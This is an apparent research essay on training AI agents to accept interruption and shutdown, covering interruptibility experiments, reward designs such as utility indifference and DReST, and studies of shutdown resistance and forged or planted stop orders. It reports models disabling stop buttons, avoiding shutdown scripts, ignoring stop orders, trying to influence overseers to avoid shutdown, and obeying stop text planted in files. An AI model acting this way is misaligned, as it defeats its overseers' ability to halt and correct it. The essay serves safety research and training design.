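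Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on a change they made to its code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it, not from the one it had chosen.

Riedl and Harrison also used Q-learning, yet their agent learned to disable its stop button. It earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed the button, which moved the agent away by remote control. The proof for Q-learning would not apply if the agent's updates treated those forced moves as results of its own choices, which may explain why it learned to disable the button.

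Their remedy was to disguise the interruption. When someone presses the button, the agent's inputs switch to a simulation in which it is still at work and still earning reward. After the interruption, the agent stays in the simulation until a copy of it that no longer learns has guided the machine back to work.

| Setup, with 1,000 steps per trial | Reward | Disabled the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
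| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions hidden by the simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, but immediate return to the real world | 9,758 | No |

The second row shows that an agent never interrupted in training can also end up with no habit of resisting. But that agent had stopped learning by then and had never had a reason to try the button. The 9,967 in the fourth row includes simulated reward because the machine spent 263 steps away from work or on its way back.

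The last setup was fragile. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being away from work, the agent disabled the button every time, but with the gradual return it did not. They did not prove that the method always works, and it fails if an agent can detect or change the switch to the simulation.

A training team that already works in simulation can get the same benefit without deceiving the agent, by continuing the interrupted attempt in a copy of the simulation and scoring the result there. This also gives the agent practice in accepting interruptions, which it can't get if it never notices them.

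### What random cutoffs teach a language model

Language models start with habits from earlier training, so their behavior in such tests can be hard to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the off-switch test without training them on it or explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the safety measure, close to the maximum. But its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, and when the tile stopped it, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but in four other environments, so their study does not show how training would change a language model's response to the off-switch.

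Language-model training comes closest to rehearsing interruption when it cuts off a model's reasoning. Hard cutoffs already do this, but they give no reward for an unfinished attempt. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead reward the best answer the model can give from incomplete reasoning.

In the AnytimeReasoner method, the model generates up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning about a math problem, and copies of that reasoning are cut off at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model writes four short answers from each copy. The reward is the average score across the cutoffs, weighted by how likely each cutoff is.

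With equal weights, reasoning that supports the right answer from token 3,000 onward scores 0.75, because it passes at three of the four cutoffs. Reasoning that supports it only from token 7,000 onward scores 0.25. Outcome reward would give both a 1. The method also gives more credit to the reasoning that led up to the first right answer than to later reasoning.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems. At every reasoning budget, it was more accurate than a model trained with GRPO, and its reasoning was shorter even when it had the full 8,000 tokens. Two length penalties they tried for comparison also shortened the reasoning, but reduced accuracy and made training unstable. On a 7-billion-parameter model, AnytimeReasoner raised average accuracy across the cutoffs by up to about five percentage points. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026)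 proposes an additional reward when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer, and a penalty when it makes a correct answer wrong.

This training produces useful partial work, which reduces the reward lost to a stop but does not make the model indifferent to stops. If a model is right 40% of the time after 2,000 tokens and 60% after 8,000, a stop at 2,000 still lowers its average reward by 0.2. The model had no way to prevent the cutoff, so it could neither learn nor show resistance in the experiment.

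Models without such training often handle interruptions badly. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted several open-weight models during math and programming problems. Accuracy was usually lower when they ended the reasoning section early and forced an answer than when they stopped it later. On hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, the models put this reasoning in code comments.

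This means the stop did not end the models' reasoning, but it isn't evidence that they wanted to keep running, since they may have been following a habit of reasoning before answering. If a team counts only reasoning tokens, models can also reason in the answer section without those tokens being counted. Qi and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens in training, which left little room for this.

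When asked to hurry, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once on hard tasks, and accuracy dropped by as much as 30%. When the interruption changed the problem, models often doubted the new information and kept working on the old version, and performance fell by up to 60% when the change came late. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training models on simulated interruptions, with a reward for correct answers and penalties for these failures.

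### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Interrupting a chain of reasoning leaves only text behind, but a tool-using agent may already have moved 400 of 1,000 customer records to a new format, started two servers and sent half of a set of emails. Rewarding useful partial work would encourage the agent to move the records in batches that each leave the database usable. The agent would still lose reward whenever an interruption kept it from finishing.

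A team that wanted to rehearse interruptions in such tasks would need to choose the moments carefully. An agent can prepare at step 49 if the stop always comes at step 50, and it can gain by hiding its confusion if a supervisor stops agents that look confused. A random draw that the agent can't see or influence avoids both problems. A 5% chance of stopping at every step is too high for long tasks, since fewer than 1% of 100-step episodes would run without interruption. The team could instead pick a fifth of all episodes and stop each of those at a random step.

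At the chosen step, the software could save the environment and run two copies. In the first, the agent continues undisturbed, and the result determines the score for everything it did before that step. In the second, the agent receives the stop signal, and the team scores its response separately, perhaps with a bonus for stopping cleanly, which the next section covers. An agent that had disabled the stop earlier would gain nothing in the first copy, and any steps it spent doing so would lower its score if the team penalized them.

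The simulated environment also needs to give the agent a real way to avoid the stop, such as editing the script that halts it or scheduling a program that restarts it. Otherwise the training doesn't test restraint, because the agent practices stopping only when it has no alternative. The team should record attempts to avoid the stop even when they don't affect the reward.

Sub-agents complicate matters because they can learn from each other's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often takes over and brakes, but not when the car behind is too close. The rear car, though never interrupted itself, therefore learns to follow dangerously closely, which keeps both cars moving.

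El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that even separate agents whose individual algorithms ignore interruptions can go wrong in this way. They solve this by removing the experiences affected by an interruption from every agent's data, which works if the agents can detect when any of them has been interrupted. In a system of language-model agents, the team's own software could supply that information. But the proof concerns algorithms like Q-learning, and the remedy might not work for GRPO.

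Researchers have begun to test tool-using agents on interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, in which users interrupt a web agent partway through a task to add to, revise or withdraw part of a request. The paper measures how well and how efficiently six models adapt, but does not train them to. It is unclear whether any AI developer trains its agents by stopping them at random during tool-using tasks.

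## Rewarding agents for stopping cleanly

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls AI systems "corrigible" if they cooperate with their creators' corrections, even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist them. The obvious way to train an agent to stop is to give it a bonus for stopping cleanly, which means promptly and with its work in a safe state. But a bonus of the wrong size can teach the agent to prevent stop orders or to provoke them.

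### How large the bonus should be

Suppose a coding agent is partway through a repair and has a 70% chance of passing if it continues. A pass scores 1, so continuing is worth 0.7 on average. The training team sets one score for stopping cleanly when ordered to and another for ignoring the order.

| Score for a clean stop | Score for ignoring the order | What training favors once the order arrives | What training favors before it arrives |
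|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 on average (no penalty) | Ignoring it | Neither preventing nor provoking it |
| 0.4 | −1 | Stopping | Preventing it, for a gain of 0.3 |
| 0.7 | −1 | Stopping | Neither preventing nor provoking it |
| 1 | −1 | Stopping | Provoking it, for a gain of 0.3 |

Whether the agent obeys depends on the gap between the two scores, which the team can make as large as it likes. Once the gap is large enough that the agent will obey, its incentive beforehand depends only on the score for a clean stop, and only a score of exactly 0.7 removes that incentive.

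No fixed score for stopping cleanly can keep an agent indifferent to a stop order throughout an episode. Suppose passing scores 1, failing scores 0 and a clean stop always scores 0.7. An agent with a 95% chance of passing then gains an expected 0.25 by preventing the order, while a stuck agent with a 10% chance gains an expected 0.6 by provoking it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building agents that want to be shut down, and argues that their incentive to manipulate people into shutting them down is not a serious problem. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that these agents might behave badly on purpose, or do harm to prevent anyone from turning them back on.

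The same difficulty arises whenever a reward depends on an event the agent can influence. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert hall that hands wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people wearing them. The robot learns to give everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. One remedy in the paper is to base the drinks reward on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked identification.

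A training team could treat stop orders similarly. It would decide at random, outside the agent's environment, whether and when to order a stop, then score the agent against that decision even if the order never reached it. An agent that disabled the stop signal would keep working past the chosen step and receive the −1. An agent that set off an alarm to get itself stopped would earn no bonus, because the team had not decided to stop it. The size of the bonus would still matter a little, since an agent can avoid a late stop by finishing early.

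### Paying exactly what the agent gives up

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the outcome by compensating it for what it would lose.

The LessWrong reference page *Utility indifference* gives the formula for the compensation:

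θ = (best expected score from carrying on) − (best expected score after a stop)

If carrying on is worth 0.7 and the best the agent can do after a stop is write a handover note worth 0.1, θ is the difference, 0.6. Adding 0.6 to the agent's score after a stop makes stopping worth as much as carrying on.

Designers can't work out θ in advance because they can't foresee the best strategy the AI will find. The page credits Armstrong with stating this problem precisely but not with solving it. Training makes the calculation harder, because a reward for stopping that was right when the agent passed half its tasks is too small once it passes 90% of them. For an agent that plans ahead, the calculation also has to use the agent's own expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their methods must use the agent's model of the world wherever that model differs from reality. For example, a reward of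 0.7 would not satisfy an agent that wrongly expects 0.9.

Even a perfectly calculated reward for shutting down leaves some problems unsolved. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the agent receives the reward it would expect from the moment it reaches the off-button. The agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but the paper finds this result brittle. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent does not solve the problem, because its choice is then often undefined. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can make an agent follow shutdown instructions, but only under several conditions, including that the human stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and any sub-agents. Thornley and colleagues add that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its off-switch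 working.

In a simulation, a team can avoid the calculation by using the two-copy method from the previous section, which scores the response to a stop order separately from the work before it. Suppose the agent responds to the order eight times from the same saved state, stopping cleanly six times for a score of 1 and ignoring the order twice for a score of 0. The clean stops then have an advantage of +0.25 and the other two responses have −0.75. Adding 10 to all eight scores would leave these advantages unchanged, so the size of the bonus no longer matters. The agent's earlier actions get no credit from the bonus, so the bonus doesn't reinforce provoking the order.

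A drawback of this method is that the agent also receives no credit for earlier actions that make a stop easier, such as working in safe batches. A team that wants the agent to prepare for stops has to reward preparation directly.

### Making the agent neutral about length

Thornley and colleagues instead want an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time, but still does the best job it can in whatever time it has. They define preference by behavior, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

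They don't want the agent to prefer short episodes, because it might then pay to hasten its own shutdown. They therefore designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), where a trajectory is the course of one episode. The agent attempts the same task many times in a series, and can choose how long each attempt lasts. In their test environments, the agent collects coins on a small board and can press a button that delays the end. The reward for a coin is

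λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in an attempt of the length it chose. In the exponent, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

The fraction c/m puts short and long attempts on the same scale. If the best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short attempt and 4 in a long one, collecting that coin gives c/m = 1 in both cases.

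The other factor discourages repetition. If the agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i−1)/k times, so the exponent measures how far the chosen length's count is above or below that number. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one twice. On the third attempt, (i−1)/k is 1. Choosing short again gives a factor of 0.9^(2−1) = 0.9, while choosing long gives 0.9^(0−1), or about 1.11.

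An agent that could remember its earlier choices would alternate between the lengths. The training setup therefore hides those choices and makes every attempt in a series look the same. The agent can't vary its choices according to a plan, so its best option is to choose at random. Over 32 attempts with λ = 0.9, an agent that always chose the long attempt and collected everything available would earn about 15.9. One that chose each length with equal probability would earn about 32.7 on average. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected reward under DReST chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

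A team would rarely know m exactly on a real task. Thornley and colleagues tested how much this matters by not dividing by m and varying the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Even when one coin was worth ten times as much, the agent chose the less rewarding length more than about a tenth of the time. A lower λ would allow for larger errors in m.

### From coins to shutdown

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of DReST carries over to new situations. They trained neural-network agents on 976 small boards, including rotated and reflected copies, and tested them on 200 boards with new designs. Neutrality in the table is 1 if the agent chooses evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The coin scores are relative to the most the agent could have collected in the time it chose.

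| Training method | Coins, ordinary reward | Coins, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time, so these agents were far from choosing evenly between lengths. The higher coin scores on new boards surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that random choice may have kept the agents from memorizing the training boards. On the training boards, agents with the ordinary reward did better.

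A later version of the study applied DReST to two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task with two short options and two long ones, with one good and one bad option in each pair. On new kinds of tasks, Qwen's probability of choosing a long option fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose the bad options.

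The more important test was whether the models would give up points to influence when shutdown happened, a choice they had not faced in training. For example, suppose a short run is worth 2 points and a long one 10, with an 80% chance of a short run. The agent can give up 1 point to cut that chance to 20%. This raises its expected score from 3.6 to 7.4, so an agent that maximizes its expected score will do it. But it also lowers the score for a short run from 2 to 1 and for a long run from 10 to 9, so an agent that ignores its effect on the odds of shutdown will keep its point.

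On 500 prompts with this structure, DReST reduced Qwen's mean probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on at most 1% after it. This is good evidence that the training carried over to a related choice, though 0.23 to 0.30 is still high for an agent that has to accept shutdown reliably. The models also chose from written options and never operated tools.

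In the first version of the study, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model the option of influencing a human overseer to avoid shutdown. After DReST training, the model tried to influence the overseer on 47% of 100 prompts, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. If pressing the button gives the agent time to collect many more coins, it should do so. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. That argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

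Cullen and colleagues anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that their measure counts only how well the agent uses the time it chose, and that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent that maximized total coins would have to prefer longer episodes, which is the preference they want to avoid. They also point to Thornley's argument that a neutral agent can be useful outside these simple boards. Almost any real action leaves some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one, and the agent tries to do well in both, much as a person who can't change the odds of dying still plans for next year. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this argument.

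How much an agent loses by being neutral probably depends on who controls the running time. A coding agent loses little if the operator decides how long it may work. But if a task needs a second hour and the agent has to request it, a neutral agent may not do so. Software that grants extensions automatically could recover much of that loss.

A neutral agent won't give up anything to change the odds of shutdown, but it also has no reason to leave them alone if it loses nothing by changing them. In a control test in the later version of the study, Qwen was close to indifferent about influencing shutdown when it lost nothing by doing so. Thornley and colleagues expect that agents will lose something by resisting in practice, and a training team could ensure this by penalizing every step spent on resistance.

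Neutrality about length does not discourage acquisition within an episode. If a second machine raises the pass rate in both short and long runs, an agent trained with DReST has as much reason to take it as any other agent does. The same is true of a password or a customer database. But DReST can multiply any underlying reward, so a team can subtract a penalty for taking the machine from that reward, as long as it also accounts for the penalty when calculating m. Neutrality also covers only the agent's own running time, so a sub-agent it starts could still resist shutdown.

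### Finishing the task first

Developers do not appear to have published results from training tool-using agents with DReST, but several studies have tested how existing models respond to being stopped. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

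Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate only to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to request the problem that triggered the shutdown.

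| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied, in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied in every run where the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Google DeepMind concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous and the models had tried to finish what they took to be their main job. Gemini's reasoning often included the idea that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind does not claim that these instructions would work everywhere, and Schlatter's team had less success with its own clarified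 versions.

A commenter on the post objected that the models may still recognize that avoiding shutdown helps them finish, and just give more weight to explicit instructions. In that case, each new form of resistance would need its own instruction. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but a training team faces the same problem either way. Outcome reward favors finishing, and unless stopping also scores well in some episodes, training gives the models no reason to put stopping first.

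### Real and forged stop orders

A model might also keep working because it doubts that the order is real. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting models check the order's digital signature. They inserted a stop order partway through recordings of agents at work and asked a model to respond. It could stop, delay, refuse or check the signature. The recordings came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. With seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of order and ten positions in each recording, the design called for 63,000 tests.

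Models disobeyed in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which models could not check the order, and planned 300 responses per model on each benchmark. In a third set of tests, they hid a stop order in files or query results that the agent read while working. The agent should have ignored these orders because they did not come from its operator. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

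| Model | Disobeyed, signature available | No valid stop, signature available | No valid stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
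| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues compare the first and third columns of percentages, but the two columns use different scoring. Without signatures, they counted every reply that did not register a stop as disobedience, whereas with signatures they counted empty or malformed replies separately. Comparing the second and third columns is therefore fairer. In that comparison, signatures still helped six of the seven models, but DeepSeek did much worse with them. The signature instructions may have made it harder for DeepSeek to give a valid reply.

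Without signatures, the models that most readily obeyed genuine stop orders also tended to obey planted ones. Gemini obeyed 96% of genuine orders and 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Qwen ignored every planted order but also almost half the genuine ones. An agent with a high compliance rate may therefore stop for anyone who can place text in a file.

When models could not check a stop order, they most often ignored the one that said they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop immediately. They failed to stop in 20.6% of tests with this order on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% when the order said a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Fable 5 ignored the budget order in 70% of the Terminal-Bench tests without signatures and in none of those with them. Kimi responded to one budget order by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before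 running out of budget." A model that has learned to finish within a visible budget may treat the message as a reason to hurry, although these tests can't show where the habit came from.

Models did not always stop when they knew that an order was genuine. In the developers' sessions, 61% of disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. In 18.5% of the disobedient responses whose reasons could be classified, the model was confused, agreeing to stop but using the command for delaying. In another 26%, it said that the task came first. On the two benchmarks, disobedient models mostly kept issuing task commands, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would miss most of the disobedience.

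The tests measure how a model responds to an order it has already received. They do not show whether it would prevent the order from being given. Because the tests blocked the model's commands, they also do not show whether it would have left its work in a safe state.

### What to put in the training data

These results suggest that a training set needs stop orders from managers, schedulers and budget systems, with and without reasons, and at every stage of a task. Late orders deserve particular attention because, on SWE-bench with signatures, disobedience rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and models more often said they were nearly finished. The set should also include budget warnings that do not order a stop, so that the agent learns to tell "finish soon" from "stop now."

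The training set should also include forged stop orders, with the highest score given for continuing the task. Suppose 5% of stop orders are forged and the agent can't tell which. If a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, always stopping scores 0.95 on average, so training favors obeying any text that looks like an order. With a signature check, the agent can score 1. But if each tool call deducts 0.02 and only 1% of the orders are forged, checking gains 0.01 on average and loses 0.02, so training favors skipping it. The team should therefore exempt the check from the deduction.

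The score for a clean stop should depend on the state of the environment as well as the agent's reply. If the agent is stopped after moving 400 of 1,000 customer records, the grader could allow it three more steps to complete or undo the current batch, shut down extra servers and cancel scheduled programs. The grader should give no credit for task progress after the stop order, or the agent could use the cleanup steps to finish the job. It should also check for programs that would restart the agent later.

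As in interruption rehearsal, some simulated episodes should put the stop mechanism within the agent's reach. Any tampering with it should score below an honest failure.

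## Testing whether restraint lasts when nothing is charged

Charges and bonuses act only during training. Once an agent is in use, nobody computes a reward, so any restraint has to come from what it has already learned. A coding agent that trained with a charge of 0.3 for the second machine, and now almost never requests one, could have learned any of these rules:

- Narrow habit: don't request second machines.
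- General thrift: don't take anything the task can do without.
- Charge avoidance: don't take anything that is likely to lower the score.

In training, a second machine always incurs the charge, so the three rules lead to the same actions and earn the same rewards. Which rule the agent learns depends on its earlier training and on which one it picks up most easily.

A narrow habit is real restraint, but it covers only one resource. An agent that avoids charges will take the machine whenever it believes that use is free. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more dangerous version, arguing that highly capable models with misaligned goals would behave well only as long as they expected supervisors to penalize them, and would seek power more directly once they detected that training was over. An agent can learn to avoid charges without having such goals,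 for example because its instructions always listed a price.

### How much training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) formalize this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent in training learns a goal that assigns points to each state of the world, and they consider every goal for which the agent's training behavior was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

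Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose one goal that fits the training gives 5 points for being shut down and fewer points for each of nine other states, which the agent could revisit repeatedly. An agent with this goal might shut down. But swapping the 5 points with the points for any of the nine states produces a goal that fits the training equally well, because the agent visited none of these states in training. Under the new goal, carrying on is better because the agent can collect the 5 points repeatedly, whereas it gets points for shutdown only once.

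So for every goal that favors shutdown, at least nine favor avoiding it. If all the goals that fit are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least 9/10, or n/(n + 1) when there are n such states. The proof also requires that the agent care enough about future rewards and that the new situation not lead to any state it visited in training.

The proof covers only shutdown, but similar reasoning could apply to a credential that was never available in training and that opens up many new states. However, the proof requires an entirely new environment, which fits this case poorly because a coding agent with a new credential would still read files and run tests as before.

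Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the goals are equally likely. If you came across an unattended albino snake, you could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you apply what you already know about theft and cruelty. Thorstad argues that models likewise learn the relevant features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

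This is a strong objection to the figure of n/(n + 1), but it doesn't settle what an agent learns from being charged. Someone who has only seen snakes guarded by cameras may have learned not to steal snakes, not to steal, or not to steal on camera. Each lesson applies to new situations according to its meaning, and the person's past behavior fits all three. The same is true of the three rules the agent might have learned.

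Varied training can exclude some of the rules an agent might learn. If a team charges for ten kinds of resource, a habit of avoiding only second machines no longer earns the most reward. A rule of avoiding whatever is charged for is harder to exclude, because it works under every charge the team could impose. The team could keep charging in episodes whose instructions say that use is free, but the agent might learn only that the instructions are false.

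### Five ways to tell the rules apart

The obvious test is to remove the charge, but this is often uninformative. If the agent never saw the charge, an episode without it looks the same as one with it, so the agent should show the same restraint under all three rules. The test works better if the agent could see the charge or its remaining budget during training and the tester then hides that information. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trained search agents to work within different budgets, found that one variant of the training left agents dependent on explicit budget signals because they had not learned to ration searches by themselves. Restoring the signals did not help agents trained with the full method.

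The tester can announce that the price of using the machine is zero. This gives an agent that avoids charges a reason to take the machine, while an agent with a narrow habit or general thrift still has none. The agent may read a price as permission, as with the day-care fine, so the announcement should repeat that the agent may use only what the task requires. The tester should also ask the agent afterward whether use was free, in case it overlooked or disbelieved the announcement.

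A tester can offer the agent a resource that training never charged for, such as access to a paid archive of past bug fixes. An agent that learned only to avoid second machines may accept it. An agent with general thrift will decline it if the task doesn't require it. An agent that avoids charges may also decline, in case the archive turns out to carry one, so the tester should make the offer both with and without saying that use is free.

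The test should include longer tasks, some that require the second machine and some that don't. An agent that has learned never to use more than one machine will fail the tasks that need two. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to take machines it doesn't need. If it has a 1% chance of requesting an unneeded machine at each decision point, it will do so at least once in about 18% of tasks with 20 decision points and 63% of tasks with 100.

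One test is to train the agent further without the charge. If the second machine helps, outcome reward will eventually weaken any of the three rules, so the test measures how quickly that happens. In the simplified model used earlier for the credential, an agent that takes the resource in 10% of attempts needs about 53 updates to reach 50%, while one that takes it in 1% of attempts needs about 430. Slow relearning may therefore reflect only how seldom the agent takes the resource at the start. A fairer comparison is with an agent that never faced a charge but starts from the same rate of use. If the charged agent relearns much faster, the charge probably suppressed its habit of taking the resource without putting a new habit in its place.

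### A complete experiment

No published study appears to have trained an agent with a charge for taking resources, then removed the charge and offered it resources it didn't need. A first experiment could use a small model with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The team trains ten copies with outcome reward minus a penalty of 0.3 for using the second machine, and ten control copies with outcome reward alone. Both groups get the same tasks, number of updates and instructions. The instructions mention the second machine but not the penalty, and tell the agent to use only what the task requires. In four-fifths of the tasks, the second machine raises the pass rate from 50% to 75%. In the rest, no repair can pass without it, so the penalized copies can't do well by never requesting it.

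Each copy then attempts 200 new tasks that don't require extra resources, under each of four conditions. In each condition, the agent can request either the second machine or the archive of bug fixes, and it sees a notice saying either that use is free or something irrelevant, such as which data center it is running in. The team has checked that the machine and the archive are about equally helpful. The irrelevant notice shows whether adding any text at all changes the agent's behavior.

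Suppose the control copies take the machine in 85% of attempts and the archive in 60%, and the charged copies take the machine in 5% when the notice is irrelevant. The rules then predict these rates:

| What the agent learned | Machine, irrelevant notice | Machine, "use is free" | Archive, irrelevant notice | Archive, "use is free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| General thrift | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
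| Charge avoidance | 5% | 85% | 5% to 60% | 60% |
| Control copies | 85% | 85% | 60% | 60% |

The two main tests compare charged and control copies when use is free, once for the machine and once for the archive. If the charged copies learned a narrow habit, the difference should be large only for the machine. If they learned general thrift, it should be large for both, and if they learned only to avoid charges, it should be large for neither.

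The number of training runs matters more than the number of test attempts. If the true rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, testing each copy on 200 tasks raises the total standard deviation only to about 12.5, because the sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points. With ten runs per group and a significance threshold of 2.5% for each main comparison, the experiment has about an 86% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. The team should report every run separately, since an average of 45% could mean that half the charged copies avoid charges and the other half don't.

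Each copy also attempts 200 tasks four times as long as the training tasks. Half of these longer tasks require the second machine. This brings the total to 20 × 5 × 200 = 20,000 test attempts. Finally, the team trains two versions of each charged copy for 500 more updates without the charge. One version practices unrelated tasks with no second machine available, which tests whether restraint fades by itself. The other returns to the original tasks, where the second machine still helps but no longer carries a charge.

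### Models trained under a token cap

In the closest published test, *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on math problems with a hard token limit, then tested them with much higher limits.

One model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems with a limit of 64,000, it used about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original model used 27,300. Training raised its accuracy by 34.8 percentage points at the 4,000-token limit but lowered it by 30.2 points at 64,000. All 18 math training runs, across the three models, showed this reversal.

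The short answers carried over to other subjects. After math training with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the same model used 8,300 tokens on coding problems instead of 38,300, and its accuracy was one point lower. On graduate-level science questions it used 4,600 instead of 11,200, with accuracy 2.2 points lower.

Frugality thus continued after the cap was removed, but this may not be restraint. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the final answers of the model trained at 4,000 tokens and made it keep reasoning, up to four times per problem. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens but solved no more of the AIME problems at the highest limit. Training had apparently reduced its ability to benefit from longer reasoning, so it lost little by stopping early. An agent could similarly leave a second machine alone because it no longer knows how to use one.

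The results don't distinguish between the three rules either. Tokens were the only resource, so the results can't show whether a model learned a narrow habit of saving tokens or general thrift. Stating the budget in the prompt had little effect, but this is weak evidence against charge avoidance, because models that have not trained with such statements largely ignore them.

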